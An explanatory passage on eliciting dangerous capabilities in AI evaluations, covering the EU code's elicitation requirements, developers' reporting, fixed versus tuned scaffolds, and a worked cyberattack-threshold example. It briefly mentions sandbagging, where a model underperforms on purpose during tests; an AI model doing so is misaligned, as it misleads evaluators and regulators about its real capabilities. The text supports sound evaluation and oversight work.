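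At a minimum, it requires elicitation to match both what relevant misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds or tools. Expected use covers products the company is planning or considering. It also covers known uses of similar models, unless the company can rule out a similar use of its own.

The code also covers the resources that evaluators need:

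- Access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate.
- Enough computing for long runs and repeats.
- Engineering support to fix software faults and refusals that could lower the scores.
- Enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods.

These requirements cover both of Redwood's purposes, since they mention misusers and sandbagging. A company that used just a default scaffold would meet them only if it was as good as what misusers and customers could build, and that standard rises as techniques improve. The code sets no minimum number of scaffolds or engineer-weeks, so a regulator would have to judge whether the company's effort was sufficient.

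Developers have varied in how much evidence of such work they publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what eight developers had reported with the code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. The institute found no mention of any techniques for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

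Even the detailed reports were incomplete. OpenAI said it used fine-tuning, scaffolds and special prompts where relevant, but didn't say which tests it used them in. The comparison covers only what companies published, so some may have done more than it shows. It also predates the Commission's enforcement powers.

### Fixed and tuned scaffolds

Supporters of a fixed scaffold want comparable scores. If every model gets the same scaffold, a company cannot rank higher just because its engineers spent longer on the test. The evaluator also saves money and can add new models to an existing series without retesting the old ones.

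The same scaffold may still suit some models better than others, as in the GAIA tests. Testing models in a fixed scaffold shows which one does best there, which may be all a customer needs to know if they plan to use that scaffold.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a way to limit the conflict. The network, made up of nine countries and the EU, recommends always grading answers the same way, but letting the purpose of the test determine how strictly to standardise the prompts and settings that produce them. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do should look for the conditions that suit it.

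A tuned scaffold better represents what determined users could achieve, since they can keep working until something succeeds and may have larger budgets than evaluators. But tuning can make a model look more capable than it is if the engineers adapt the scaffold to the test. The network warns about this and advises evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

Tuning scaffolds also creates a dilemma over publication. Critics argue that low scores may create false confidence if evaluators build worse scaffolds than commercial developers do, but that publishing better ones helps other people draw more capabilities from the models, including dangerous ones.

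METR's comparison weakens both objections for general software tasks. Its scaffolds seemed to do about as well as the companies' products, so weak scaffolding probably did not make its scores far too low, and publishing the scaffolds would have given users little they could not already get. A specialised hacking scaffold that clearly beats everything available would be more dangerous to publish.

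An evaluator could publish the score and the amount of effort without releasing such a scaffold, but then outsiders could not repeat the test. The EU's code partly solves this problem. A company can demonstrate that its results are reproducible by securely giving the AI Office its elicitation techniques and other materials. Regulators could then check the work, but the public and other researchers could not.

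Evaluators could also give every model the same amount of engineering effort, such as two engineer-weeks, instead of the same scaffold. This would avoid favouring models that happen to suit the default scaffold, and readers would know how hard the evaluator had tried. It would cost more, and the results would still depend on the engineers' skill and luck.

### Reading a report with two scores

Suppose an institute tests whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. It has set a danger threshold of 50%, above which it thinks misusers could do serious harm. One engineer spends three weeks improving the scaffold. A colleague then runs the original scaffold and each week's version on 100 tasks the engineer has never seen.

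| Scaffold | Engineer-weeks | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold | 0 | 32 |
| Tuned | 1 | 52 |
| Tuned | 2 | 59 |
| Best found | 3 | 61 |

A decision-maker should treat this model as above the threshold. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the best score is about 51% to 71%. The 32% score with the common scaffold doesn't change this conclusion, because someone misusing the model can choose the better scaffold. The lower score shows only that the common scaffold failed to bring out much of what the model could do.

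The effort matters because it suggests who could reach the threshold. Many criminal groups could assign one engineer to the work for three weeks. One week might also be enough, but 52% is too close to the threshold to tell. If the engineer had needed a team of 50 and secret information about the model, fewer people could have achieved the same result, and the decision-maker might have had more time to respond.

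The common-scaffold score is still useful for comparisons. If last year's model solved 20% of the tasks in the same scaffold, the new score of 32% suggests progress. But the gap between the two models at their best may be larger or smaller than 12 points, since the scaffold may suit one of them better. The decision-maker should also check how the institute set its threshold. If the threshold was based on an older model's score in the common scaffold, the decision-maker should compare it with the 32%, not the 61%.

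The weekly gains shrank from 20 points to 7 and then 2, so more scaffold work of the same kind would probably add little. Fine-tuning or a much larger token budget might still produce another large gain, so the best score is not an upper limit. Three weeks of scaffold work would not rule out sandbagging either.

The decision would be harder if the best score had been 45%. The confidence interval would run from about 35% to 55%, and even a more precise score below 50% would show only that this engineer had not reached the threshold in three weeks. A company that keeps the model on its own servers could release it with monitoring, retest it as scaffolds improve and withdraw it if necessary. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so a company that plans to publish them should require a best score well below 50%.
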